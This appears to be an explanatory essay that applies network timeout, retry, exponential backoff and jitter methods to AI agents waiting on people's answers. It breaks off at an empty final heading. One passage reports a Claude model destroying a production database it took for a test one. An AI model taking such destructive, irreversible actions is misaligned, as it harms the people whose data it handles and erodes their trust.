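# Timeouts, retries and hedged requests as models for AI agents waiting on people

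## Waiting for a reply that may be late or lost

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, some of which need an answer or approval from a person. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to change the structure of a customer database. Halfway through, the agent finds two copies, staging (for testing) and production (used by live customers), and asks which one to change. Ten minutes later, it has received no reply. The agent can keep waiting, ask again, ask someone else, drop the job, or pick a copy and carry on.

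Programs that exchange messages over a network have faced nearly the same choice for decades. A client (the program that sends a request) waits for a server (the program that answers it). The timeout is how long the client waits before it stops treating the reply as merely late and does something else. Engineers have good methods for setting timeouts and for deciding what should happen when they run out. In 2026, some coding products put timers on their agents' questions. Whether the engineers' methods work for agents that wait on people depends on whether their assumptions about the server also hold for the responder, the person whose answer or approval the agent needs.

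### Why silence is ambiguous

At least four things could explain why the developer hasn't answered the question about the database. A notification may have failed to appear, so the developer never saw the question. The developer may be slow, perhaps because the answer needs checking. The developer may have gone home. The developer may also have read the question, meant to deal with it later and moved on to something else. Asking again helps if the message was lost, but not if the developer can't be reached, for example on a plane. A colleague could stand in for an absent developer, but that would waste the colleague's time if the developer were already typing the answer.

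It is normal for a user to be away when an agent asks a question. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes users who tend to switch to other activities while an agent runs.

A computer that gets no reply to a message cannot tell whether the other machine has crashed or is temporarily unresponsive, or whether a message was lost or delayed (Kleppmann, *Distributed Systems*, Cambridge lecture notes, 2021). A temporarily unresponsive machine is much like a busy person. For example, a program written in a language such as Java sometimes stops all its work to clear out unused memory, and on a large system the pause can last several minutes. Other machines may treat it as crashed before it resumes where it left off.

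The sender also cannot tell whether the work it requested was done. Kleppmann gives the example of an online shop that asks a payments service to charge a card. If no confirmation comes back, the charge may or may not have gone through, and repeating the request may charge the customer twice. Engineers guard against this by making requests idempotent, so that each has the same effect whether the server carries it out once or several times.

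None of the four computer cases covers a message that someone reads and sets aside. The message arrived and the recipient is up and working, but an answer may never come. Kalman, Ravid and colleagues (2006) suggest in *Pauses and Response Latencies* that one explanation for the timing of email replies is that overloaded people either answer at once or put a message aside and rarely return to it.

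### Why the sender falls back on the clock

A sender sometimes has better evidence than silence. Under TCP, the protocol that delivers web pages and much other internet traffic, the receiving computer can report which pieces of data have arrived, and those reports reveal a gap faster and more precisely than a timer does. But the reports can also go missing. *Requirements for Time-Based Loss Detection* (Allman, 2020), a best-practice document from the body that sets internet standards, therefore treats the timeout as the last resort that every reliable protocol needs, since a sender "can only truly depend on the passage of time". A read receipt or a calendar entry might likewise help an agent, but a missing read receipt is as ambiguous as a missing answer.

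Kleppmann points out that a timeout can detect crashes without error only in a system where every message arrives and there is a known upper limit on how long a reply can take. Without that limit, an expired timer justifies only a suspicion. Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), built a method on such suspicions. Every machine regularly sends a message to show that it is running. If machine A receives nothing from machine B within the set time, A puts B on a list of suspects. If a message from B arrives later, A takes B off the list and lengthens its timeout for B, which makes the same mistake less likely next time. Chandra and Toueg also designed the way machines use these suspicions to agree on a value so that, even if the suspicions stay wrong for ever, the machines may fail to reach a decision but never reach conflicting ones.

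### Latency, percentiles and long tails

Latency is the time from sending a request to receiving its reply. Take an invented record of 20 questions that an agent put to one developer, with the latencies in minutes, sorted from shortest to longest:

1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8, 15, 50, 480

The mean wait for the 20 answers is 30 minutes, but 18 came sooner than that, and half came within 3 minutes. One answer took eight hours, which is 80% of the total waiting time. Without it, the mean falls to about 6 minutes. The mean therefore describes neither the usual wait nor the very long one, which is typical of long-tailed waiting times, where most waits are short and a few are many times longer.

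Engineers therefore describe latency by percentiles. The 95th percentile, or p95, is the time within which 95% of requests get an answer. Here it is 50 minutes, since 19 of the 20 answers had come by then. The p99 and p99.9 are the equivalent times for 99% and 99.9% of requests, but 20 answers are too few to determine them.

A long tail also means that the longer the agent has waited, the longer it should expect to go on waiting. When it sends a question, it can expect to wait 30 minutes on average. Ten minutes of silence rules out 17 of the 20 cases, and the remaining three have another 5, 40 and 470 minutes to run, an average of almost three hours.

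If we add a 21st question that the developer never answered, every figure above stays the same, because that question has no latency. But the longer the agent waits for a reply, the more likely it is that none will ever come. When the agent sends a question, that chance is 1 in 21. After ten minutes, four questions are still open and the chance is 1 in 4. After an hour, two are open and it is 1 in 2.

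Real reply times have a distribution of the same shape. Kalman and colleagues measured more than 170,000 replies from emails by employees of the energy company Enron, a university's course forums, and a website where people paid for answers.

| Collection | Mean latency | Replies within the mean | Replies within ten times the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enron emails | 28.76 hours | 86% | 97% |
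| University forums | 23.52 hours | 80% | 99% |
| Paid answers | 1.58 hours | 84% | 97% |

From this they derive the rule that once ten times the mean response time has passed, one can be more than 95% confident that no reply will come. For the Enron emails that would be twelve days, which is too long to be of much use to an agent with a half-changed database. The rule is also poorly supported, because the study counted only messages that got a reply. About 3% of those replies came after the cut-off, but the chance that a reply is still coming also depends on how many messages are never answered. If people eventually answer 90% of messages, about one in five of those still open after twelve days will get a reply. The 95% figure holds only if more than about a third of messages are never answered. The evidence for the shape of the distribution is solid, since it recurs in three quite different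 settings and for most individual users, but the evidence for the cut-off is much weaker.

Occasional slow replies matter more when a job depends on many replies. *The Tail at Scale* (2013), by Google engineers Jeffrey Dean and Luiz André Barroso, gives the standard example of a server that typically responds in 10 milliseconds but takes a second or more for one response in 100. A request that needs one such server is slow 1% of the time. A request that needs responses from 100 of them is slow 63% of the time, because the chance that all 100 are quick is 0.99^100, or 37%. The invented developer takes more than ten minutes over 15% of answered questions. If the delays are independent, a job with five questions has a 56% chance of at least one such wait.

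### Giving up too early and waiting too long

Any timeout can go wrong in two directions, and moving it to avoid one error brings on more of the other. With the invented developer the exchange looks like this:

| Timeout | Answers, out of 20, still on their way when it expires | Time spent on the question that never gets an answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 5 | 5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 3 | 10 minutes |
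| 1 hour | 1 | 1 hour |
| 9 hours | 0 | 9 hours |

On a network, giving up too early produces a spurious retry, a repeat of a request that had arrived. Allman points out that internet protocols treat a loss as a sign of congestion, so a sender that wrongly declares one also slows down for no reason. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, a guide for engineers, warns that with a very low timeout, a small rise in latency can make every client retry at once and bring the whole service down. When a client waits too long, lost data stays missing for longer, and the client ties up memory and connections that other work could use.

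An agent that gives up on a reply too early may just send a reminder that interrupts a developer who was already answering. The more serious mistake is to guess. If the agent picks a database after ten minutes and the developer's answer arrives after fifteen, the answer may come too late to matter. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 confused a production environment with a test one and destroyed a database. Backups restored only part of the data. That error didn't depend on a timeout, but it gives an idea of the damage a wrong guess between production and test can do.

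Waiting too long stalls the job, though often only partly. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one intermittently available person. While a question is pending, an agent can work on steps that don't depend on the answer, or search existing records for the answer and withdraw the question if it finds one. In this model, a slow answer does little harm until the independent work runs out. Because the agents share one person, silence may also just mean that the person is busy with another agent's question.

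To choose between the two errors, Amazon starts from the share of premature timeouts that a team is willing to accept. If that share is 0.1%, the timeout is set at the 99.9th percentile of the server's measured latency. TCP also bases its retransmission timer on running measurements. In both cases the measurements have to cover everything the reply depends on. Allman describes delays beyond the trip across the network, such as when a server has to consult other servers before it can reply. The Amazon guide describes a timeout of about 20 milliseconds that worked well except just after new software went live, because the timer also covered setting up a secure connection, which took longer than that on first contact. Similarly, a developer will take longer to answer a question if they have to read a configuration file first, so a timer based on questions they can answer from memory will expire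 too soon.

The two errors may not be equally serious. Allman observes that a sender can use a shorter timeout if it can detect and recover from a mistaken one. Whether an agent can do the same depends on what it does when no answer comes. It may keep waiting, treat the request as refused, or proceed. The first two delay the work. Proceeding does little harm if the agent can undo the step, but could do a great deal if it cannot.

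The two generals problem, a classic thought experiment, shows why sending more messages does not remove the risk of proceeding. Two armies can take a city only by attacking together, and the enemy may capture any messenger between them. A general who attacks without waiting for a reply may attack alone, but if he waits for one, the other general faces the same dilemma because he cannot tell whether his reply arrived. No finite number of messages can make either general certain that the other will attack. Kleppmann notes that the online shop escapes this dilemma only because the payments service can refund a charge.

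### Six assumptions about servers

When a timeout expires, the standard remedies are to resend the request, wait longer before the next attempt, try another server, or stop sending for a while. Timeouts and these remedies together depend on six assumptions about the servers.

1. A repeated request gets a fresh chance of a quick reply. *The Tail at Scale* gives the reason: the delay often comes from passing interference on the machine and has nothing to do with the request.
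2. Asking costs little and does not change how the server answers later requests. Amazon calls retries "selfish", because each one takes up more of the server's time, but finds them harmless as long as failures are rare or brief.
3. Replicas, meaning servers that hold the same data, give the same answer and have the same authority to give it.
4. Delays at different replicas are largely independent. Sending a second copy of a request elsewhere gains nothing if whatever slowed the first server has slowed the others too.
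5. A deadline does not change the content of the answer. Google's search engine is a deliberate exception, since it occasionally returns slightly incomplete results when a few of its servers are very slow.
6. Silence never counts as permission. A client that gets no reply may repeat the request or report an error, but it does not act as though the server had agreed.

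## TCP's retransmission timer

A TCP sender adjusts its timeout based on how long recent replies took. Each reply is an acknowledgment, a short message from the receiving computer confirming that data has arrived. If no acknowledgment arrives before the timeout, called the retransmission timeout (RTO), runs out, the sender transmits the data again. An agent could set its timer for a person in the same way, based on how long that person took to answer before.

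### The collapse of October 1986

In October 1986, throughput from the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory to the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards away, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Jacobson and Karels (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, traced much of the trouble to the TCP software on the computers at either end, which reacted to a crowded network by sending more data.

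The old rule set the timeout at twice a running average of the round-trip time. This can cope with loads of at most about 30%, where load is the share of the network's capacity in use. Queueing theory predicts that both the average delay and its variation grow in proportion to 1/(1 − load), so both are four times as large at 75% load as on an empty network. Jacobson and Karels expected round-trip times at 75% load to vary by a factor of sixteen. Above the 30% limit, a rise in load delays packets (the small units in which data travels) past their timeouts, and senders transmit second copies of packets that were only late. The copies add to the load, which delays more packets.

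The new timer measured the variation in delays as well as their average, so the timeout lengthened when delays became erratic. It was one of seven changes to the software and was only partly responsible for the recovery. Other changes limited how much data a sender could have in transit. When four connections shared one slow link without those limits, about 4,000 of 11,000 packets were repeats, compared with 89 of 8,281 when the limits were in place.

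### How the sender calculates the timeout

The current standard, by Paxson, Allman and colleagues (2011), in *Computing TCP's Retransmission Timer*, keeps two running figures for each connection, a smoothed latency and a variation. After the first measured latency R, the sender sets:

- smoothed latency = R
- variation = R/2
- RTO = smoothed latency + 4 × variation, which comes to 3R

After each later measurement R′, it updates them in this order:

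- variation = 3/4 × old variation + 1/4 × |old smoothed latency − R′|
- smoothed latency = 7/8 × old smoothed latency + 1/8 × R′
- RTO = smoothed latency + 4 × variation

The smoothed latency is a prediction, and each measurement moves it an eighth of the way towards the measured latency. Jacobson and Karels explain that part of any prediction error is noise and part is due to a bad prediction. A small step lets the noise cancel out over many measurements, but the prediction adjusts more slowly to a real change. The variation is a running average of the size of the errors. Jacobson and Karels preferred it to the standard deviation because it took less computation, with no squares or square roots.

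The larger step for the variation, a quarter, makes the RTO rise quickly and fall slowly. Errors in either direction count as variation, so even a quick reply keeps the variation high after a very slow one.

Jacobson and Karels first proposed a multiplier of 2, then raised it to 4 after seeing unnecessary retransmissions on slow dial-up lines. A TCP connection that is starting up doubles the data in transit with every round trip, so on a slow line the latency can double too. In their simplified calculation, if successive round trips take 1, 2 and 4 seconds, the variation after the 2-second trip is 1 second. A multiplier of 2 then gives a timeout of 4 seconds, which is exactly when the next reply is due, while a multiplier of 4 gives a safe 6 seconds. People's reply times don't double in this way, so there is no particular reason to use 4 for them.

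The sender uses an RTO of 1 second until it has a measurement. After that, it rounds any calculated RTO below 1 second up to 1 second, and it may set a maximum of 60 seconds or more. When the timer expires, the sender retransmits the oldest unacknowledged data, doubles the RTO and restarts the timer. This doubling, known as exponential backoff, spaces out retransmissions in case the network is overloaded. Once the sender gets a new measurement, it calculates the RTO from the formula again, which can bring it back down. After several doublings, the sender may also discard both running figures, since they are probably wrong by then, and start again from the next measurement.

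### How the timer performs on recorded traffic

Allman and Paxson, in *On Estimating End-to-End Network Path Properties*, replayed 14,433 TCP connections recorded in 1995 to see how different timers would have behaved. For each timer, they measured how long it waited before a necessary retry, in multiples of the latest round-trip time, and what share of its timeouts were premature.

| Timer | Wait before a needed retry (round trips) | Premature timeouts |
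| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed at 1 second | 8.2 | 6.14% |
| Standard formula, 1-second floor | 8.4 | 0.63% |
| Standard formula, no floor | 3.1 | 4.71% |
| No floor, variation × 2 | 2.5 | 13.64% |
| No floor, variation × 16 | 7.0 | 0.59% |
| No floor, set from the first measurement and never updated | 4.4 | 2.93% |

For about the same wait, the fixed timer expired too early ten times as often as the adaptive one, so measuring clearly helps. The fixed timer's errors were also concentrated on a few connections, presumably the slow ones. If an agent used one fixed timer for everyone it waits on, the timer would probably keep expiring too early for the people who always take longer.

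Changing the minimum timeout had a large effect, but changing the formula's 1/8 and 1/4 weights had a small one. Even the timer that used only its first measurement performed reasonably well, partly because TCP restarts the timer whenever an acknowledgment for new data arrives. Allman and Paxson warn that this timer could do very badly on a path whose latency changes suddenly.

Every setting involved a trade-off between retrying quickly and avoiding mistaken retries. About 62% of premature timeouts came from a brief latency spike, with the next round trip back below the RTO. A formula that uses only past latencies is unlikely to predict these spikes.

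### Replies to a message sent twice

If a sender retransmits a packet and then gets an acknowledgment, it can't tell which copy the receiver is acknowledging, so it doesn't know which transmission to measure the round-trip time from. In *Improving Round-Trip Time Estimates in Reliable Transport Protocols*, Karn and Partridge examined the obvious ways of handling this and found a flaw in each.

If TCP measures latency from the first copy of a packet and that copy was lost, the measurement includes the whole timeout. This lengthens the next timeout, which inflates the next such measurement. On a path that loses many packets, the latency estimate can grow without limit.

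Measuring the round-trip time from the latest copy underestimates it. If the timeout was slightly too short, the reply to the first copy arrives just after the second has gone out, so the round trip looks almost instantaneous. The lower estimate shortens the timeout, which causes more premature timeouts, and the estimate settles at an unreasonably low value.

Discarding every ambiguous measurement is better, but it fails if latency suddenly rises above the retransmission timeout. The sender then retransmits every packet before the acknowledgment can arrive, so it discards every measurement as ambiguous and never detects that the path has slowed.

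Karn's rule discards the ambiguous measurements and keeps the doubled timeout for the next packet. The sender returns to the calculated timeout only after a packet gets through without being resent. The longer timeout leaves time for an unambiguous measurement even if latency has jumped. Karn and Partridge report that one implementation's estimates stayed stable on amateur packet radio, where losses often exceeded 50%. TCP senders must now follow the rule unless they can tell which copy of a packet was acknowledged.

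### Detecting an unnecessary retry afterwards

Besides wasting a packet, a spurious retry makes a TCP sender drop to a very low rate and usually resend everything else that was in transit. Engineers have therefore devised several ways for the sender to recognise the mistake and stop.

*The Eifel Detection Algorithm for TCP* (Ludwig and Meyer, 2003) specifies how to detect unnecessary retries using timestamps. Every packet carries a timestamp, and the acknowledgment echoes it. If the first acknowledgment after a retry echoes a timestamp older than the retry's, it answers the original packet, so the retry was unnecessary. The timestamps add 12 bytes to every packet.

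*Forward RTO-Recovery (F-RTO)* (Sarolahti, Kojo and colleagues, 2009) describes a way to detect spurious retries without extra information in the packets. The sender repeats only the oldest unacknowledged packet. When an acknowledgment for it arrives, the sender transmits new data instead of repeating the rest. If the next acknowledgment covers data that the sender transmitted only once, the original packets were merely late. Sarolahti and colleagues point out that the sender can then use the late packets as latency measurements, which ordinary TCP without timestamps would have to discard. With these measurements, the sender sets a longer timeout.

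With DSACK, the receiver reports that it got the same data twice. Blanton and Allman (2004), in *Using TCP Duplicate Selective Acknowledgement (DSACKs) and Stream Control Transmission Protocol (SCTP)*, use these reports to count unnecessary retransmissions and to decide whether to undo the slowdown in sending. The report usually arrives too late to prevent the other unnecessary retransmissions.

Allman and Paxson also tried a simple timing test for premature timeouts. An acknowledgment that arrives very soon after a retry was probably already on its way. With a threshold of half the shortest round trip seen so far, the test caught 59% of premature timeouts, and only 2.5% of the timeouts it flagged had been necessary.

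Some of this would work with people. If checking a configuration takes a developer several minutes and the answer arrives ten seconds after a reminder, the developer had almost certainly started before the reminder. An agent with three open questions could apply the idea behind F-RTO by sending a reminder about only one. If answers to the others then arrive, the developer is working through the list and needs no more reminders. The nearest equivalent to DSACK is a developer replying that the agent has already asked the question.

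Timestamps are less useful with people than in TCP. An agent can give the question and the reminder separate reply buttons to find out which message the developer answered. But the developer may scroll up and answer the original because the reminder brought it to mind. On a network, sending a second copy of a segment does not prompt a reply to the first. The ambiguity that Karn and Partridge found is therefore harder to remove with people, and an agent should leave any question it sent a reminder about out of its ordinary record of response times, even when it knows which button the developer pressed.

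### General requirements for a timer

The general requirements that Allman drew up in 2020, for internet protocols of every kind, leave out most of TCP's particular numbers:

- Without any knowledge of the path, start with a timeout of at least 1 second.
- Base the timeout on several recent measurements of "feedback time", which includes any time the other side needs before it can reply, and keep taking new ones.
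- Keep a separate timer for each endpoint.
- Never use an ambiguous measurement.
- Treat a timeout as a sign of congestion and send more slowly, unless a standard method shows another cause.
- Lengthen the timeout exponentially each time it expires.

The requirements set no permanent minimum timeout, although the TCP standard does. Many TCP implementations use minimums below 1 second, and Linux has long departed from the standard formula in other ways. Allman knows of no large-scale harm from these departures, and argues that the design fails safely because even a sender whose timeout is too short must back off and slow down, which protects the network.

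Paxson and colleagues lowered TCP's starting timeout from 3 seconds to 1 based on a large study in which more than 97.5% of connections had round trips under a second. Slower connections will always retry needlessly at the start, so the standard returns their timeout to 3 seconds before they send any data. An agent contacting someone for the first time could also base its first timeout on how long other people took to reply. But people's response times vary far more than network round trips. In the Enron emails that Kalman and colleagues studied, a timeout that covered roughly the same share of replies would be about twelve days, which is useless. An agent has to use a shorter timeout that covers fewer replies, which is reasonable only if acting too early does little harm.

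The congestion rule fits networks because, as Jacobson and Karels observe, damage in transit accounts for very few lost packets on most paths, so a loss probably means that a queue overflowed. A person's silence is much weaker evidence of overload, since the person may be asleep. Still, the rule is a sensible default, because asking fewer questions helps a developer who is overloaded and does little harm if the developer is asleep. If the agent receives an out-of-office message, it no longer has to guess the cause of the silence.

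Allman also permits measurements from messages that carry no data, such as routine checks that a connection is alive, but leaves open whether these measurements help, because messages with data may take longer. Similarly, a developer's quick "yes, I'm here" is a poor predictor of how long they will take to answer a real question.

### The timer applied to one developer

Suppose an agent uses the standard formula, in minutes, to set the timer for its questions to a developer. The first four answers take 10, 6, 900 and 8 minutes. The agent asks the third question at 17:50, and the developer answers at 08:50 the next morning.

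| Answer took | Smoothed latency | Variation | Timeout for the next question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| 6 | 9.5 | 4.75 | 28.5 |
| 900 | 120.8 | 226.2 | about 1,026 |
| 8 | 106.7 | 197.8 | about 898 |

After two answers the timeout is reasonable, at about three times the usual wait. After the person sleeps for a night before answering, it rises to 17 hours. If the notification for the next question then fails to appear, the agent won't ask again until the following day. The formula makes this almost inevitable, because one very long wait produces a timeout longer than the wait itself. A quarter of the error goes into the variation, which the sender multiplies by 4, so the timeout grows by nearly the full error, plus another eighth of it through the smoothed latency.

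Recovery is slow because each quick answer now counts as a large error too. If all later answers take 8 minutes, the timeout stays above an hour until the 23rd one. A TCP connection can collect that many measurements in seconds, but an agent that asks five questions a day needs most of a working week.

Even then, the timer doesn't account for the developer going home at night. With 20 questions a day, 19 of which take 8 minutes, the timeout would fall to about 88 minutes by the next evening, and the overnight question would time out again. In *A Formal Analysis of Karn's Algorithm*, von Hippel, McMillan and colleagues found the same weakness in a network example. If 99 of every 100 replies take 60 milliseconds and the last takes 75, the estimated variation falls almost to zero between slow replies, and every slow reply causes a timeout. Their calculation leaves out the 1-second minimum, which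 would prevent these timeouts. The slow replies come at regular intervals, but the formula keeps no record of when they occur.

The table also assumes that the agent sent no reminders during the night. If it had followed TCP in full, it would have sent the first after 28.5 minutes and doubled the wait each time, sending five by morning, including one at about 00:57. The last would have gone out at about 08:33, so the agent couldn't tell whether the answer at 08:50 was a reply to the question, sent 900 minutes earlier, or to a reminder, sent 16.5 minutes earlier. Under Karn's rule, the agent discards the measurement and keeps the doubled timeout, now 912 minutes, for the next question. If the developer answers that one in 8 minutes, the calculated timeout drops immediately to 25 minutes.

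Karn's rule therefore limits the damage to one question. But it also keeps the overnight delay out of the record, so the agent sends five reminders again the next evening.

The rule works better when a change lasts. Suppose that after the first two answers the developer starts taking 40 minutes to answer each question because of a new meeting schedule. If the agent only discarded the response times for questions it had sent reminders about, its timeout would stay at 28.5 minutes and it would send a reminder about every question from then on. With Karn's rule, it sends one reminder and keeps the doubled timeout of 57 minutes for the next question. That answer arrives after 40 minutes with no reminder, so the agent can use the response time to update its timeout, which becomes 58 minutes.

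### Repairs and the data they need

The most direct fix is to stop the clock outside working hours. If the developer works from 08:45 to 18:00, the overnight answer took 15 working minutes, and the four timeouts become 30, 28.5, 30 and 27 minutes. The agent sends no reminders at night. The agent needs to know the developer's time zone, hours and holidays, which it can get from a calendar or the developer. It could also infer the hours from several weeks of past answer times, but it would still be wrong about a day off. Stopping the clock also doesn't help when an urgent question needs an answer at midnight.

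Another repair is to keep separate estimates for each channel or kind of question. A developer may answer chat in minutes and email in a day, and approve a change of wording faster than a change to a database. Allman's rule of one timer per endpoint lends this some support. But splitting the record leaves few answers behind each estimate. Twenty answers spread over two channels and three kinds of question average about three per combination, and the rare, difficult questions that most need their own timer will have the fewest. An agent could base its estimate for each new combination on the developer's overall record, then give more weight to answers from that combination as they accumulate.

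The agent could also use percentiles instead of the mean and variation. The median of the four answers is 9 minutes, and it would be the same if the overnight answer had taken a week. High percentiles need far more data. If answer times are independent and follow a stable pattern, the agent needs 59 of them to be 95% sure that the longest exceeds the true p95, and 299 for the p99. The p95 can also jump from a daytime wait to most of a night when the share of questions that run overnight rises from slightly below one in 20 to slightly above. Percentiles therefore work best after the agent has accounted for working hours.

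All three repairs need an accurate record of slow answers, but Karn's rule biases that record. Reminders go to the questions that are taking longest, so if the agent discards those, it keeps mostly quick answers and its percentiles come out too low. Leaving out questions that never got an answer causes the same bias. But the agent knows a minimum wait for each of these questions. If 28.5 minutes passed without an answer before the first reminder, it can record the latency as "more than 28.5 minutes", and standard statistical methods for incomplete waiting times can use that entry.

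### What an agent can take from TCP

There is a strong case for basing an agent's timeouts on each person's own response times. Adaptive timers clearly beat fixed ones on networks, and people probably differ from one another at least as much as network paths do. But TCP's formula is a poor fit, because a few answers a day are too few to smooth out overnight delays. A simple percentile of each person's response times, counted in working hours, would probably work better, with a cautious default until there are enough answers.

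Karn's rule applies more strictly to an agent waiting on a person, because a reminder can cause the answer as well as make its timing ambiguous. TCP's initial caution and its practice of sending less after a timeout also carry over, but the reason for caution changes. Allman and Paxson note that a premature timeout mostly hurts the sender's own connection, since by definition the network was still delivering its packets. A premature reminder instead takes up the attention of the person whose answer the agent needs.

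TCP's retransmission timer only decides when to send again. When it expires, the sender retransmits the data, doubles the wait and slows down. However many times the timer expires, only an acknowledgment from the receiver can confirm delivery. Engineers can therefore tolerate a timer that is wrong in a few percent of cases, or even one in twenty, because a mistake usually just wastes some packets and slows the connection.

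An agent that treats the same timer's expiry as permission to proceed loses that protection. In the example, it is reasonable after 28.5 minutes to send a reminder about which database to change, but the developer's silence is no evidence that they would have chosen production.

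## Exponential backoff with jitter

Exponential backoff lengthens the wait after each failed attempt, as TCP does when it doubles its retransmission timeout. Jitter randomizes those waits so that senders don't all retry at the same moment. Engineers developed both for channels that many machines share, then applied them to overloaded servers.

### From shared radio to Ethernet

In ALOHA, a radio network at the University of Hawaii, terminals across the islands reached a central computer over a shared channel. If two transmitted at once, their messages collided and neither got through. In a later version that divided time into fixed slots, a terminal with a message to send transmitted in each slot with a constant probability, no matter how many times it had already collided.

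Metcalfe and Boggs (1976), in *Ethernet*, describe 100 machines sharing a kilometre of coaxial cable with no central controller. Each machine listens before sending and waits if another is transmitting. If two start together, both stop, wait a random time and try again, and the average wait gets longer as collisions become more frequent. Metcalfe and Boggs note that a machine could "usurp the Ether" by not slowing down as traffic rises, so the software on every machine prevented this.

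When machines listen before transmitting, all those waiting for a transmission to end start at the same moment and collide. Only the random waits after the collision separate them.

The computer scientist Simon Lam had published a general version of the rule in 1975, according to a University of Texas at Austin page on his work. In Lam's version, the average wait after m collisions can be any function of m that never decreases. Ethernet uses 2^m, which doubles the wait with each collision.

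### Why the waits have to grow

Suppose n machines each have a message to send, and each transmits in a given time slot with probability p. The slot succeeds only if exactly one machine transmits, which has probability n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1). This probability is highest when p is 1/n, and for large n that maximum is about 37%.

If each machine transmits in a slot with a fixed probability p of 1/10, ten machines succeed in 39% of slots. A hundred machines succeed in only about one slot in 3,400, because nearly every slot contains several transmissions. They need a p of about 1/100, but no machine knows how many others are waiting, and each can observe only its own collisions. If each machine starts at p = 1 and halves it after every collision, p reaches 1/128 after seven collisions, and 100 machines then succeed in 36% of slots. For 100,000 machines, ten more collisions are enough. If the average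 wait grew by one slot per collision instead, each machine would need about 100 collisions when 100 machines are waiting and about 100,000 when 100,000 are.

Jacobson and Karels argue that a TCP sender is in the same position, since it competes with a changing number of other senders, which it cannot count. Slower backoff can work if the population is finite and senders know the overall traffic, but Jacobson and Karels consider exponential backoff the only scheme with any hope of working in the general case.

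Servers show a similar pattern. *Exponential Backoff in Distributed Systems* compares ways for many clients to submit jobs to one queue. When clients retried at fixed intervals, throughput fell to zero beyond about 400 clients. With an Ethernet-style method, throughput stayed high, though lower than under light load.

### The limit with an unlimited population

Jacobson and Karels add in a footnote that with infinitely many users, even exponential backoff does not guarantee stability, although it "almost" does. They cite a proof by Aldous (1987), in *Ultimate instability of exponential back-off protocol for acknowledgment-based transmission control*. In the proof's idealised model, new senders keep arriving, each with one message, and none ever gives up. The channel is stable if it keeps returning to a state with no messages waiting, within a finite time on average.

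*The Instability of all Backoff Protocols* (Goldberg and Lapinskas, 2026) provides the basis for an intuitive explanation of why exponential backoff is unstable. Waiting messages can be grouped by how many collisions each has had. If λ new messages arrive per slot on average and none gets through, the group with k collisions grows until it holds about λ × 2^k messages. Each of them transmits with probability 1/2^k, so a full group adds about λ transmissions per slot, whatever k is. Group k takes roughly 2^k slots to fill, so after t slots about log₂ t groups are full, and together they produce about λ × log₂ t transmissions per slot. As that number rises, slots with exactly one transmission become rare.

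Some messages do get through on a real channel, but Aldous proved that the number of transmissions still has a positive probability of growing at this rate forever, however low the arrival rate. The growth can be extremely slow. With one new message per hundred slots, the same rough calculation gives 2^100 slots, or about 10^30, before the waiting messages average one transmission per slot.

Aldous conjectured that no other set of waits would do better than doubling, if each wait depends only on how many collisions the message has had. *Instability of backoff protocols with arbitrary arrival rates* (2022) proved this for all but a narrow class of rules. The previous general proof covered only arrival rates of at least 0.42 messages per slot. Goldberg and Lapinskas proved the full conjecture in 2026. A wait that grows only as a fixed power of the number of collisions does much worse than doubling,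 because with probability 1 only finitely many messages ever get through.

Real networks avoid the problem because they don't meet the model's conditions. Stable backoff rules exist for a fixed set of machines that each keep a queue of messages. Goldberg and Lapinskas point out that Ethernet relies on queues and on dropping packets, which means that a sender eventually stops retrying.

Two questions that reach a person at the same time both stay in the inbox, whereas two radio messages would collide, so the theorem does not apply directly to an agent's questions. The agent still has a reason to lengthen its waits, because it doesn't know how long the person will be away. If it doubles the wait after each reminder, it sends few reminders whether the person is on a coffee break or on holiday.

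### Adding jitter

Backoff alone does not separate clients that fail together. Redisson's *Exponential Backoff and Jitter in Java*, a guide from a software company, gives the example of 500 copies of a program that time out at the same moment. Because they run the same code with the same settings, all 500 retry after 1 second, again at 3 seconds and again at 7, so the bursts get further apart but stay the same size.

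To break up the bursts, each client picks its wait at random. First it calculates the capped exponential wait, where the first retry has n = 0:

- E = min(cap, base × 2^n)

The three common kinds of jitter then choose the actual wait as follows:

- full jitter = random(0, E)
- equal jitter = E/2 + random(0, E/2)
- decorrelated jitter = min(cap, random(base, 3 × previous wait))

With a base of 1 second and a cap of 30 seconds, and with the base standing in for the missing previous wait at the first retry, the possible waits in seconds are:

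| Retry | No jitter | Full jitter | Equal jitter | Decorrelated jitter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0–1 | 0.5–1 | 1–3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0–2 | 1–2 | 1–9 |
| 3 | 4 | 0–4 | 2–4 | 1–27 |
| 4 | 8 | 0–8 | 4–8 | 1–30 |
| 5 | 16 | 0–16 | 8–16 | 1–30 |
| 6 | 30 | 0–30 | 15–30 | 1–30 |

Full jitter halves the average wait, and sometimes the wait is almost zero. Equal jitter guarantees a wait of at least half of E, the exponential delay before jitter. Decorrelated jitter bases each wait on the previous wait instead of the number of failures. The average wait grows by about half each time until the cap limits it, but a few high draws can bring the wait to the cap much sooner than doubling would.

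In *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* (2015), the Amazon engineer Marc Brooker compared these methods in a simulation where many clients start at once and try to update the same database row. When updates conflict, only one succeeds and the rest must retry. According to *The default jitter*, a blog post on the results, exponential backoff with full jitter took about 2.5 times as long as retrying with no backoff, but needed only about a third as many requests. Redisson reports that backoff without jitter took longer and needed more requests than the jittered versions. Equal jitter took much longer than full jitter and needed slightly more requests.

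Contention in the simulation is extreme because every client tries to access the same row at the same time. The simulation is good evidence that jitter helps in that case, but it doesn't show that jitter helps a client with no competitors.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, now builds full jitter into the libraries that customers use to call its services. AWS's *Retry behavior* sets the base delay at 50 milliseconds for brief faults and 1 second when the service has told the client to slow down, with a cap of 20 seconds. By default, a client makes only three attempts, including the first, so it never reaches the cap. AWS says these settings became the default on 10 November 2026, though not yet in every programming language.

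### Amazon's limits on retries

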